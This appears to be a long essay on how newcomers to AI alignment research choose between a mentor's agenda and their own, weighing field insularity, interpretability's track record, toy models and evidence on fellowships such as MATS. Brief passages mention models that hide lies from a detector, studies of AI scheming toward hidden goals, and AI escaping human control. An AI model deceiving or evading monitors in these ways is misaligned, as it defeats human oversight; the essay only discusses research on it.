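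Leo Gao, another researcher, thought that a lot of alignment work was streetlighting, but that interpretability might be a real first step toward a solution. Wentworth agreed about interpretability. He thought most of it was bad, but that it seemed to reward the right things and might plausibly solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it appeared to have. Interpretability is the agenda that best fits the advice to join an established one, so Wentworth's argument is much weaker against that advice than his essay suggests.

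His account of recruitment is also shaky. He blames student clubs in effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, for bringing too many ordinary undergraduates into alignment. He would rather recruit people about as skilled as physics postdocs and have them form a community mostly separate from the current field. But the MATS commenter said that only about 20% of fellows in the last four programs had been undergraduates, and that AI safety student groups were only the sixth-largest source of applicants in the latest round.

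### New directions can come from old ones

For someone choosing an agenda, the most useful reply to Wentworth came from a commenter who thought he was far too confident that Bob's work was useless. Theoretical objections to debate usually concern the worst case, so they don't prove that debate can never help, even when combined with other methods. The commenter suspected that people often decide a problem is too hard to solve by trial and improvement because they stopped at the first obstacle.

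The commenter agreed that alignment also needs new candidate solutions, often based on theory, but thought researchers often find new directions while improving on old ones. On this view, an Iterator can invent proposals, look for flaws in them, and test them experimentally. Someone who joins an established agenda would then be well placed to find the next direction, since they would know where the current methods fail.

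This is a good answer to the idea that joining an agenda means giving up originality, but it does less to answer Wentworth's main worry. The commenter claimed only that iteration leads to new directions within a paradigm, and thought the field's biggest insights have mostly come from other subjects, like economics, game theory, evolutionary biology and physics. That view gives some support to Wentworth's wish to recruit from outside.

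Another commenter supported iteration by quoting a 2017 post by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. LeCun pointed out that people built steam engines before they understood thermodynamics, and airplanes before they had a theory of flight. But early engineers could watch an engine fail and build another, while the builders of a very capable AI system may not get a second attempt if it escapes human control.

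Much of the disagreement is about time. Wentworth thinks interpretability might work if researchers had ten times as long, and tsvibt calls ordinary science great but too slow to solve alignment. Neither has shown that anything else is faster. If time is short, a newcomer has reason to worry both about joining an agenda that might take fifty years and about spending five years alone on a question that turns out to be confused.

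### A standard that nobody tests

A newcomer who worries about one mentor's bias can ask several mentors, but this only works if their biases differ. The model of a mentor's rating in the previous section had a single term for bias, *b*. That term can be split into a part *c* that every mentor on the agenda shares and a part *d* that is particular to one mentor:

rating = *q* + *c* + *d* + *e*

As before, *q* is how good the idea really is and *e* is random error. If the individual biases are independent and average out to zero, asking more mentors brings the average rating closer to *q* + *c*, but it doesn't remove *c*.

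The way researchers advance could keep it there. Senior researchers decide what counts as good work, and newcomers who do that kind of work get papers, references and jobs. Some of them later become senior and judge newcomers by the same standard. The field could fail to learn how large *c* is even if everyone involved is careful and honest.

One of Wentworth's commenters described the incentive using economist Robin Hanson's distinction between the "outcome game", in which people try to support decisions that later prove correct, and the "consensus game", in which they support decisions that are popular now. Quick and serious consequences encourage the outcome game, but researchers can't yet observe which methods will align AI systems as capable as people. The commenter expected that, until they can, agreeing with the consensus would be the better way to gain influence.

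Outside review could help, but much of the field does without it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field whose researchers often share funders, friends and offices, and publish many findings on their own websites. Joining the AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, requires earning the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they don't publish in traditional machine learning venues. One reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

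Transformer also reports concerns that studies of scheming, in which AI systems pursue hidden goals, could fail in a similar way to experiments about 50 years ago that tried to teach apes language, because a small group that already expects dangerous behavior may read too much into ambiguous results. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of this research, so the outlet has no obvious financial reason to exaggerate the problem.

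Newcomers can all rise by matching one untested standard of good work only if senior researchers agree on that standard, and the safety researchers who compared AI-written proposals often disagreed. The argument is more plausible within one agenda or one employer, where people have already chosen to work with each other.

A field can also discover that its standard is wrong. Gao recalled that GPT-2 was unpopular with many academics, and that almost nobody noticed an early paper on how language models improve with scale. Those academics had to change their minds when larger models kept getting better. Alignment researchers sometimes get similar corrections, as when a random vector turned out to work as well as the one chosen for RMU. So far, though, these corrections concern whether a method works on current models.

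### Why people choose interpretability

Critics of interpretability suspect that money and reputation have made it more popular than its results justify. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott make this complaint in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), where they say that more than a decade of research has produced almost nothing of lasting value.

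Several early interpretability results did not hold up. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model, but researchers found that some maps barely changed when they replaced parts of the model with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in a larger model, but those neurons performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, its leading interpretability method at the time.

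Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that attention to interpretability should depend on its track record, not primarily on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". They present much more evidence about the track record than about why people pay attention to the field. They also favor representation engineering, a rival approach that Hendrycks has worked on, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. This doesn't make their examples wrong, but a newcomer shouldn't treat Hendrycks and Hiscott as neutral judges of where the field should put its resources.

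In a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, academic researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why people work on mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

Saphra and Wiegreffe described how students' demand for interpretability supervisors drew some academics who study language into the subject. People sometimes take this to mean roughly the reverse, that a large supply of supervisors draws students into interpretability. The two effects could reinforce each other, since every academic who moves into interpretability can take on more students. The number of mentors on an agenda therefore partly reflects what previous newcomers wanted to study, and they may not have known which problems mattered either.

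Transformer also reports that researchers in natural language processing are frustrated with newcomers to interpretability, who they say tend to reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. If these researchers are right, a mentor who knows an agenda well may still not know that someone outside it has already done the project.

### Working on an agenda without knowing why

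Newcomers can take these warnings seriously without giving up a mentor. In *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, Akash and Thomas Larsen (2022) list mistakes they had often seen newcomers make. One is working on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding why it would help solve alignment as a whole. Their examples are circuits, from interpretability, and infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when the world is too complicated for it to model completely.

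They think this harms both the newcomer's judgment and the research, because the newcomer doesn't know what a solution has to achieve. Suppose a mentor asks a fellow to find activity inside a model that shows when it is lying. If the mentor wants to monitor a system that may try to hide its lies, the detector has to work even when the model tries to evade it. A fellow who doesn't know this could build a detector that works on simple true-or-false questions and believe the project had succeeded.

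Akash and Larsen also warn against treating an authority's way of dividing up the problem as a fact. Newcomers often hear that alignment consists of outer alignment, which means rewarding an AI system for the right things, and inner alignment, which means making sure the system adopts the goals its builders intended. They start working on one or the other without considering that someone proposed this division and that a different one might be more useful. Akash and Larsen suggest writing down some naive ideas before reading all the literature, since it is harder to ignore other people's frames afterwards.

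They recommend trying to solve the whole of alignment as an exercise. They expect the solutions to be bad, but think the exercise shows people which obstacles keep coming back. A newcomer proposes a solution, finds a way to break it, repairs it and breaks it again, perhaps with a few friends. This is close to what tsvibt recommends, and a fellow can do it in the evenings while working on a mentor's project. Someone who has tried it can ask the mentor which of the recurring obstacles the project is meant to remove.

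Akash and Larsen acknowledge that people can go too far in the opposite direction on each of these points. tsvibt also warns that independence can become an excuse for not listening. He has seen newcomers respond to a lesson from an experienced researcher by asking what alignment even means. He considers the question important, but thinks people often ask it because it challenges the easiest assumption to challenge, and so they miss what the researcher was trying to teach them.

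## The middle position: join for the skills, then choose your own problem

Some researchers think newcomers should learn from a mentor, and perhaps work on the mentor's agenda, without adopting the mentor's view of what the alignment problem is and how their work would help solve it. For example, a fellow in an interpretability stream could learn to compare results with a baseline and spend a year studying what happens inside models, while staying undecided about whether such research will make advanced AI safe.

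A fellowship usually provides a mentor, an agenda and a framing together. Ngo, Nanda and tsvibt all think a newcomer can accept some of these without the others, but they disagree about which to be wary of.

### Taking the parts separately

Ngo puts the mentor first, and suggests in *AGI safety career advice* that the best mentor may work outside alignment. This advice only makes sense if a researcher can pick up an alignment agenda later. A student in a good machine learning lab learns to write code and design experiments from a professor who may have no view of alignment to pass on. But some of the training may not carry over. Nanda has found that research taste from other fields often translates poorly and can come with unhelpful habits.

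In Nanda's version, newcomers borrow problems at first, and he doesn't mind whether the problems in their early throwaway projects are new or important. He thinks they should be pickier later. In 2025 he thought interpretability was nearing the end of a fad for small improvements to sparse autoencoders, a fad that included papers he had worked on, and he often saw newcomers working on ideas that the field had moved past. To practice choosing, he suggests spending an hour writing down at least 20 ideas and then looking for the best ones.

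He also tells people who want to make AI safer to check whether a less crowded subfield appeals to them. He thought AI control and scalable oversight were neglected compared with interpretability. The MATS figures for summer 2026 are consistent with this, since interpretability had more applicants per stream. Someone who learned to run experiments on language models in one of these subfields could probably use most of those skills in the others.

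tsvibt worries most about the framing. He tells newcomers to assume they are already deferring to other people on many important questions, which he considers normal and necessary. They should find out where they are doing it and gradually start to investigate for themselves, taking particular care with background questions that determine what they go on to study. A fellow who wrongly trusts a mentor about which layer of a model to examine might lose a day. A fellow who wrongly trusts a mentor that future AI systems will work much like today's could lose years.

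In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), Nanda suggests deciding which of an expert's opinions to trust by asking whether the expert would know if they were wrong. He is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with mathematicians, because mathematicians find out whether their proofs work. He would also trust a Cambridge mathematics professor about mathematics but not about how best to teach it. By this test, a newcomer should trust an interpretability mentor much more about experiments than about whether interpretability will help align advanced AI.

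Taking an agenda from an expert works badly without the expert's mentorship. In his *FAQ* (2021) for alignment researchers, Rohin Shah imagines a newcomer who asks an expert what to work on and is told "robustness", which roughly means that AI systems behave reliably in unfamiliar conditions. The expert has a detailed picture of how robustness would reduce the risk from AI, but one word conveys very little of it. A newcomer who starts a project right away will probably improve robustness in a way the expert didn't have in mind.

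Using illustrative numbers, Shah gives this project perhaps a 1% chance of valuable progress, and gives perhaps a 50% chance to a project on another problem that the newcomer has thought through. The expert may well be right that robustness matters more, but it would have to matter 50 times as much to make up for the lower odds. Shah later added that the newcomer could also work on the expert's agenda with the expert as a mentor, and that this would probably do more good than either project.

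tsvibt's *Dangers of deference* (2022) gives a similar reason to be careful. People who adopt someone else's opinion don't get the detailed thinking behind it, so they can't use it well to direct their work or revise it correctly when new evidence arrives. He suggests deferring "inquisitively", which means treating the opinion as something to investigate.

### Conviction comes before judgment

Nanda warns that new researchers tend to become convinced of their ideas before they can judge them, which is a reason to defer to a mentor early on. As a made-up example, suppose one in ten of a beginner's ideas is good, and the beginner feels sure of 80% of the good ideas and 60% of the bad ones. An idea the beginner feels sure of then has about a 13% chance of being good, hardly better than the 10% for an idea picked at random. A beginner in this position should let a mentor choose any project that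 will take months.

If the beginner learned to feel sure of only 10% of the bad ideas, the 13% would rise to 47%. But people learn this mainly by finding out which of their ideas were bad, and someone who only works on a mentor's ideas gets few chances to do so. So the same warning is also a reason for newcomers to test their own ideas later. Nanda advises them to write down why an idea seems good and what they expect to happen before they test it.

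Shah thinks junior researchers should generally defer to their advisor when choosing projects, and rely more on their own convictions over time. He has very rarely seen a first-year doctoral student's research intuitions beat a professor's, but has seen it more often from the fourth year on. By that standard, a newcomer on a twelve-week fellowship should expect to defer on project choice throughout.

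A fellow can also become convinced of a mentor's agenda too early. After three months among people excited about control, a fellow may feel sure that control is essential, yet be no better at judging that than at judging their own ideas. They can do good work on the project without having made up their mind about the agenda.

### Building an independent view

When Nanda was entering the field, people told him he needed an "inside view". They meant an argument he could follow from basic beliefs to a conclusion (such as that interpretability is worth working on) without relying on anyone's authority. He thought that before he graduated he had to work out which research directions were useful, and the anxiety almost made him give up on AI safety.

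He took a year out instead and did three internships. He worked on mathematical safety research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on fairness and bias at DeepMind, and on interpretability at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He then joined Anthropic to work with Chris Olah. He wasn't sure it was his best option, but he expected he could leave within a few months if it went badly. Most newcomers can't count on three internships in a year, but a few short projects in different subfields would have some of the same benefits.

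During that year he asked the researchers he met how their work would matter. His usual question is "so, why, concretely, does your research direction reduce existential risk from AI?" He also asks people how they disagree with other researchers and why they aren't working on something else. Once he has paraphrased several people's reasoning correctly, he can see where their views conflict.

He looks especially for cruxes, claims that would change what a person works on if they changed their mind about them. Some researchers turn out to have chosen their agenda because they enjoy it or are good at it. That may be sensible for them, but it gives a newcomer no reason to think the agenda is important.

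Nanda doesn't expect anyone to reason everything out from scratch. He began by thinking that AI seemed dangerous because intelligence is important and smart people were worried. Over time he replaced parts of this with more detailed arguments, but he still deferred to others on many steps. He suggests spending about 10% of one's time in the long run (half a day a week for a full-time fellow) on questions of strategy, and more before a major career decision.

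He also distinguishes between what he concludes on his own and what he believes after taking other people's opinions into account. He expects the second to be more accurate and relies on it for big decisions, but he tries to tell others which one he is giving them. If a newcomer joins an agenda only because a respected researcher likes it, the next newcomer may count two people in its favor when only one has thought about it.

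This separation also lets a researcher work wholeheartedly on an agenda they doubt. Nanda imagines ten good safety researchers with different beliefs. He would give each a 10% chance of being right, but he thinks he would get far more done by picking one at random and fully adopting that person's views. Suppose exactly one is right. Someone who splits a year equally among the ten agendas spends about five weeks on the right one. Someone who picks a single agenda has a one-in-ten chance of spending the whole year on the right one, which also averages about five weeks. But a full year on one agenda should produce more than ten times as much as five weeks, because a beginner would need most of those five weeks to learn the tools.

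Nanda adds that not everyone needs an inside view. An engineer or research assistant can find someone they trust and do what that person thinks is best. The advice to build an inside view matters most to people who hope to choose their own research problems, who also lose the most from a bad framing.

### A model of the trade-off

A simple model shows how much harm a framing can do before it outweighs the skills. The model is illustrative and all its numbers are invented. A newcomer has *H* years in which to do useful research. Working alone, they produce 1 unit a year, or *H* units in total. If they first spend a year as an apprentice, they produce 0.5 units in that year and 1.5 units a year afterwards. But they lose a share *c* of that later output because they inherited a framing that points them at worse problems. (This *c* is different from the shared bias in the earlier formula for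 a mentor's rating.) Apprenticeship wins if

0.5 + 1.5(*H* − 1)(1 − *c*) > *H*

With five years, the left side is 0.5 + 6(1 − *c*), which exceeds 5 when *c* is below 25%. With two years, the apprentice has only one year to use the new skills, and even if the framing does no harm, produces 2 units in total, the same as working alone.

| Years available | Output alone | Output with apprenticeship, if *c* is zero | Apprenticeship wins if *c* is below |
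|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Never wins |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 30% |

The limit stays below one third however many years the newcomer has. If the framing reduces the apprentice's later output by a third, they produce 1 unit a year, the same as someone working alone, and never make up for the slow first year.

In the middle position, the apprentice can later drop the framing. Suppose *H* is 5 and *c* is 40%. An apprentice who keeps the framing throughout produces 4.1 units, compared with 5 if they had worked alone. One who drops it after two of the four remaining years produces 0.5 + 1.8 + 3 = 5.3 units. That is only 0.3 units more than working alone, or about ten weeks of work at the higher rate. If changing problems takes longer than that, they would have done better alone.

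The model leaves out a lot, most importantly the chance that a newcomer working alone never produces anything. If that chance is 30%, their expected output over five years falls from 5 units to 3.5, and apprenticeship is the better choice as long as *c* is below 50%. The model also leaves out that people working alone may improve with practice, and that their own framings may be just as bad. Both the solo researcher's steady 1 unit a year and the apprentice's 50% gain are guesses.

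Assuming a year-long apprenticeship may make the two-year case look worse than it is. Suppose the apprenticeship instead lasts three months, with output at the same low rate, and raises later output to only 1.25 units a year. Over two years, it is then the better choice if *c* is below about 14%. A newcomer who expects AI to change the field very soon therefore has more reason to consider a short fellowship than a long one.

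The model also counts average output, but Ngo describes research as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects and directions account for most of the value. A framing that barely affects someone's typical project could still lead them to ignore the one direction that would have mattered. But a well-trained researcher may be more likely to recognize that direction and make it work.

### What if people don't leave?

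One objection is that people who plan to move on often won't. tsvibt says people often go years without questioning assumptions, when doing so would greatly change what they want to think about, and by then they are too settled in a research life built on those assumptions. Studies of researchers' careers provide evidence on whether they get stuck. Even people who stop to reconsider will judge the agenda with taste they learned while working on it.

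It isn't easy to notice that you're deferring to a consensus. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, tsvibt recalls newcomers going around at workshops asking established experts, including him, what was important and what they should work on. He tried to get them to see that they were adopting a consensus to defer to, but never really figured out how.

People who hold the middle position can reply that newcomers should prepare, before they start, to leave the agenda later. A newcomer could begin by spending an hour writing out the case for the agenda, as Nanda suggests doing for AI safety as a whole, and use any time left over to question the weak parts and add counterarguments. A newcomer building a lie detector might notice that the case depends on the model being unable to evade the detector. They should also mark which steps they have checked and which they are taking from their mentor,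 as *Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends for opinions in general.

The case should also include what would change the fellow's mind. If they can't yet judge the technical arguments, they can write down what would make them stop trusting the mentor. *Tools for deferring gracefully* gives examples, such as visible errors that matter to the expert's case or a history of plausible arguments that turned out to be wrong. tsvibt recommends giving someone "stewardship, not authority" over one's judgments, so that the newcomer keeps track of how well the steward does and can take the job back.

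A review date gives the newcomer a time to act on all this. At MATS, a good date would be shortly before a fellow commits to the extension, when changing direction is still fairly easy. It also helps to separate the review from the daily work. tsvibt quotes Descartes, who wrote that someone rebuilding their house needs another place to live in the meantime. Similarly, a fellow could decide to finish the current project whatever they come to think of the agenda, and then question the agenda without feeling that they have to quit immediately.

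A second mentor should work on a different agenda, since someone on the same agenda is likely to share the first mentor's assumptions. The second mentor doesn't have to supervise the project. They could read the written case every few months and say which step they don't believe. The fellow could then take that objection back to the first mentor.

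## Do mentors improve researchers, or do programs select strong ones?

The trade-off model's 50% gain from a year with a mentor was a guess. People who finish alignment fellowships tend to publish and find jobs in AI safety, but programs that turn away most applicants can pick people who would have done well anyway.

Suppose 2,000 people apply to a fellowship, and 200 of them would get a safety job within two years with or without it. The program admits 100 people, and its selectors are skilled enough that 60 of those admitted are among the 200. Even if the fellowship teaches nothing and impresses no employer, 60% of its alumni will have safety jobs two years later, compared with 7% of the people it rejected.

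The difference between fellows and rejected applicants has two parts:

observed difference = effect of the program + selection difference

The selection difference is how far apart the two groups would have been if the program had never run. In the example, it accounts for all 53 points. It is hard to estimate because nobody can watch the same person both attend a fellowship and miss it.

Studies of elite colleges show how much selection can explain. The economists Dale and Krueger compared people who had been accepted by similar sets of colleges, and whom admissions officers had therefore rated about equally. For the general population, they found no evidence that attending the more selective college paid off. *Elite Schools and Opting In* (Ge, Isaac and Miller, 2018) used a variant of this method and found that the apparent benefit for men disappeared after controlling for selection. Fellowships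 may well do better, because fellows get far more individual attention than most undergraduates, but a list of successful alumni can't show that they do.

### How well selectors can predict success

The selection difference depends on how good the selectors are. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another unsigned analysis of the program's selection data, gives some idea. For a random pair of fellows from the same cohort, one who later published and one who didn't, a statistical model using only their applications ranked the published fellow higher 72 to 78% of the time in four cohorts, compared with 50% for guessing.

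These figures are probably too high, because the model was tested on the same fellows used to build it, and the cohorts were small. For a cohort of 21, the 95% confidence interval ran from 56% to 97%. But everyone in the data had already passed selection. Telling a strong fellow from a slightly stronger one is harder than telling a strong applicant from a weak one, so applications are probably more informative across the whole applicant pool.

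Mentors' ratings of fellows were harder to predict. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three cohorts. Scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, helped predict who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings (MATS, 2026).

The ratings may be part of the problem. Mentors scored fellows separately on subject knowledge, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but a mentor who scored a fellow highly on one usually did so on the rest. A single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation, so the ratings are a poor measure of whether a fellow's research skill improved.

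So the selectors at MATS can predict who will succeed to some extent, but far from perfectly. The program could therefore also have an effect, but this doesn't show that it does.

### What alumni have gone on to do

MATS tracks its alumni's publications and lists each person under the last phase they attended, so readers can compare fellows who left after the main program with those who stayed for the funded extension.

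| Cohort | Published, main program only | Published, continued into extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

Over the four cohorts, 75% of fellows who continued had published, compared with 59% of those who didn't continue. The extra months of funding and supervision may have caused the difference. It may also reflect selection, because fellows whose projects are going well have more reason to continue and a better chance of getting a place, and they are also the most likely to publish.

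*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows who continued. Three quarters of them published a paper, a blog post or code. About five months after the program, 61% worked on AI safety full-time, and another 22% did some safety-related work. The retrospective has no matching figures for rejected applicants.

Anthropic reports that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time. The publication rate is high for a four-month program, but Anthropic designs the fellowship to produce public work. A good paper may also come more from the mentor's idea than from anything the fellow learned.

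The hiring figure reflects two rounds of selection. Anthropic chooses its fellows from a large pool, watches them work for four months, and then decides whom to employ. Even if the fellows learned nothing, Anthropic would know much more about them than about other applicants, and could confidently hire the best.

Field-wide figures have similar problems. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and gives a preliminary estimate that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. The profiles include people who were still in a fellowship, which probably raises the estimate. More than 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship, so two programs could each count the same person as a success.

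### What alumni think helped them

Another approach is to ask the alumni. MATS surveyed them in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. The analysis of the survey counts what they credited for the program's impact on them:

- greater research or technical skill, 32
- a stronger résumé, 30
- professional connections, 24
- a reference from their mentor, 21
- individual support from MATS staff, 13
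- something else, 6

The written conclusions don't match this list. According to the analysis, alumni named connections and a stronger résumé more often than skill, but in its table, skill comes first and connections third. The conclusion holds only if résumés, connections and references are combined, which gives 75 mentions compared with 32 for skill. MATS has apparently not released the individual answers, so outsiders can't check whether the table or the text is wrong.

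The employment figures in the same analysis also look unreliable. All 18 respondents from one cohort are listed as working at a frontier AI company, and 94% of them at a safety organization. Someone on a company's safety team could count as both, but it would be surprising if nearly everyone did. The written summary gives a lower range for safety employment, from 50% to somewhat over 80%.

People who are doing well are more likely to answer a survey from a program they attended, and according to the analysis, the results should be treated as an upper bound. The publication tracker provides a rough check. In cohorts 6 and 7, about 74% of survey respondents said they had published, compared with 76% of alumni in the tracker. In cohort 5, all 10 respondents had published, compared with 65% of alumni in the tracker. The tracker's figures are more recent, so alumni had more time to publish. Still,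 the survey seems to have attracted unusually successful people mainly from cohort 5.

Fellows can also answer honestly and be wrong about what helped them. A fellow who became a better programmer over twelve weeks may credit the mentor, though that much programming anywhere would have helped. The survey is better evidence that fellows value several things about MATS than that any of them caused their success.

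*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of such programs, separates two questions about an alumnus who gets a job: whether they would have applied for it and got it without the program, and whether the employer could have hired someone else just as good. A program adds a researcher to the field only if the answer to both is no. For a newcomer deciding whether to find a mentor, only the first question matters, because someone who becomes a much better researcher has benefited even if their employer had an equally good second choice.

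### Mathematicians who lost their professors

The best evidence that supervisors affect careers comes from a case where political persecution, rather than talent, determined which students lost their supervisors. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) studied 690 people who received mathematics doctorates from German universities between 1923 and 1938. In 1933 and 1934, the Nazi government dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors, or 18%, mostly because they were Jewish or had Jewish ancestry.

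The dismissals affected the 33 departments very unevenly. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while many others lost nobody. The dismissed professors made up 18% of the total but produced 47% of citation-weighted publications.

At the top ten departments, 25% of students later became full professors, compared with 12% elsewhere. But talented students often moved to those departments, so the gap reflects both teaching and selection.

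Waldinger separated them in three steps:

1. He measured each professor's quality by how often other researchers cited the papers they published between 1925 and 1932. A department's quality was the average for its professors.
2. He calculated how much the dismissals changed the quality of each department and its ratio of students to staff.
3. He used only those changes to estimate how faculty quality affected students, by comparing how results changed in affected departments with how they changed elsewhere.

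This method compares each department with its own past, which controls for permanent differences between departments. It also controls for anything that affected all German students in a given year. It assumes that results in the two groups of departments would have followed similar trends without the dismissals, and Waldinger tested this assumption in several ways.

Waldinger reported the effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation, a measure of how much departments typically differed.

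| Outcome | Average for all students | Gain from better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | 16 points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 |

Each gain is slightly more than half of the average, so the effects are large. Times Higher Education reported that the students of highly cited professors suffered most, and that Waldinger ruled out having more students per professor as the cause. Some departments lost professors who were below their average, which helped separate the effect of losing good staff from the effect of losing any staff. The results also held when Waldinger left out Jewish students, who faced persecution themselves.

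This result is harder to apply to a twelve-week fellowship, which is about 8% as long as the roughly three years the students spent on their dissertations. If the benefit grew in proportion to time, a fellowship with better supervisors would raise the chance of a top publication by 1 percentage point instead of 13. That estimate may be too low, since a beginner could learn the most useful habits in the first few weeks, but nobody has measured this.

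When professors fled Germany, their students lost not only teachers but also people who could recommend them for posts, and this alone could have kept some students from becoming professors. Losing a supervisor halfway through a thesis also disrupted students' work, so the damage from losing a good supervisor may be greater than the benefit of gaining one.

Mathematicians could also check each other's proofs. Other mathematicians had read and used the results of a highly cited professor in 1930, so students had good reason to want to learn from him. But critics of established agendas point out that a highly cited alignment researcher may have earned the citations by working on the wrong problem. Waldinger's results support the claim that good mentors improve people's careers within a field, but not that the field's best-known mentors have chosen the right problems.

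### Writing an early paper with a top scientist

Much briefer contact with a senior researcher could be closer to what a fellow gets. In *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, Li, Aste and colleagues (2019) studied 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics to see whether those who published at least one paper with a top scientist in their first three years did better later. They counted the 5% most cited scientists in each discipline that year as top scientists.

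To reduce selection effects, they paired junior researchers from similarly prestigious institutions who had similar numbers of papers and citations in those three years. Only one researcher in each pair had coauthored with a top scientist. They included only people with at most ten early citations, whom they expected to benefit most. They then counted citations from the fourth to the twentieth year of each career, excluding citations to the early papers.

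| Field | Pairs | Citations with a top coauthor | Citations without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell biology | 468 | 316 | 247 | 28% |
| Chemistry | 1,443 | 260 | 210 | 24% |
| Neuroscience | 1,602 | 315 | 273 | 15% |
| Physics | 1,362 | 343 | 249 | 38% |

The differences are smaller than Waldinger's, but they lasted nearly two decades. Part of the reason is probably access, since researchers with an early top coauthor later wrote with other top scientists more often, about 1.8 times as often in chemistry.

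But Li and colleagues couldn't rule out that top scientists attract the best students. They call this an ineradicable confounding factor, though they think collaboration is the more likely explanation. Their confidence seems a little high, because a professor choosing a student knows how the student talks about a problem and responds to criticism. Publication records don't show this, so two people with identical records could still differ in ways the professor noticed.

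The matching could also hide some of the benefit. Li and colleagues paired people who had similar citation counts over the same three years, during which one of each pair wrote with a top scientist. If the famous coauthor attracted some of those citations, the other person reached the same number without that help and may have been the stronger researcher. It isn't clear which of the two biases is larger.

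Researchers who didn't already stand out gained the most. Among those outside the top 10% of their peers for early papers, citations and institutional prestige, 27% of those with an early top coauthor were top scientists in the twentieth year of their careers, compared with 16% of the rest. For people in the top 10% on all three, a top coauthor made no detectable difference. These percentages come from before the matching, so they reflect more selection. With controls for early record and prestige, researchers with an early top coauthor had only 14 to 19% higher odds of becoming top scientists, depending on the field.

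Dale and Krueger found something similar among undergraduates. As Waldinger notes, students from disadvantaged families earned more if they attended a more selective college, although students in general did not. People with good connections and a strong record may have several ways to learn or get hired, while people without them may depend on one. If alignment works the same way, a fellowship would most help the applicants who impress its selectors least and are therefore least likely to get in.

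Li and colleagues included only people who kept publishing for at least 20 years, so their study can't show whether a senior coauthor helps someone get a research position, which a newcomer to alignment has to do first.

Waldinger's study is still a good reason to think that better supervision can cause better careers. Li and colleagues add weaker evidence that less contact may be enough. A good mentor very likely teaches an alignment fellow something, but the 50% gain in the trade-off model has no direct support, especially for a three-month program.

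### Comparing people near the admission line

A fellowship could measure its own effect by comparing the later success of applicants it barely admitted and applicants it barely rejected. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The two groups should be almost equally strong, so a sudden jump in success at the admission cutoff would probably come from the program.

Not everyone above the line attends, and some people below it get in later. The study therefore has to scale up the jump in results:

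effect of attending = jump in success at the line ÷ jump in attendance at the line

If people just above the admission cutoff are 50 percentage points more likely to attend than people just below it, and 5 points more likely to be doing safety research two years later, attending raised their chance of doing that research by 10 points.

In summer 2026, MATS scored applicants to its empirical track on research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and about 600 people with the highest scores could then apply to individual streams. MATS found that streams almost never wanted the lowest scorers in that group, so someone ranked 590th was hardly more likely to become a fellow than someone ranked 610th. The jump in attendance at this cutoff would therefore be close to zero, and the formula would give a useless answer.

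A better study would compare the lowest-ranked applicants who got offers with the highest-ranked people on the waiting list. MATS put about 63 people on that list. The mentors in each stream ranked their own applicants, so the study would make the comparison within each stream and then combine the results. MATS describes selection from applications as "fundamentally noisy", which helps the study because applicants ranked close together are then likely to be about equally able.

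Some rejected applicants will attend a later cohort or find another mentor. In MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 26% of applicants for summer 2026 said they had applied before. A study comparing accepted and rejected applicants would have to keep people in their original groups whatever they did next. Otherwise it would move the most persistent rejected applicants into the accepted group and reintroduce selection bias.

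The main difficulty is numbers. Suppose that 50% of people just below the line and 65% of those just above it go on to do safety research. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs this many people in each group:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 170

One cohort is far too small to show whether mentors improve researchers. MATS could get an answer sooner by holding a lottery among applicants its mentors consider about equally good. If it gave 40 places per cohort to lottery winners and also followed 40 applicants who lost, it would have enough people after five cohorts. Mentors would lose some control over whom they teach, but perhaps not much, given how poorly applications predict the ratings mentors give.

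No fellowship appears to have published a study like this. The title of *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* continues "nobody has run the study", and *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* was still seeking collaborators to examine what fellows would have done otherwise.

Such a study should measure research skill as well as employment, because a lottery winner might get a job through a mentor's reference without having learned much. MATS already tests research taste when it selects applicants. It could give a new version of that test to lottery winners and losers a year later, and have people who don't know who attended grade the answers.

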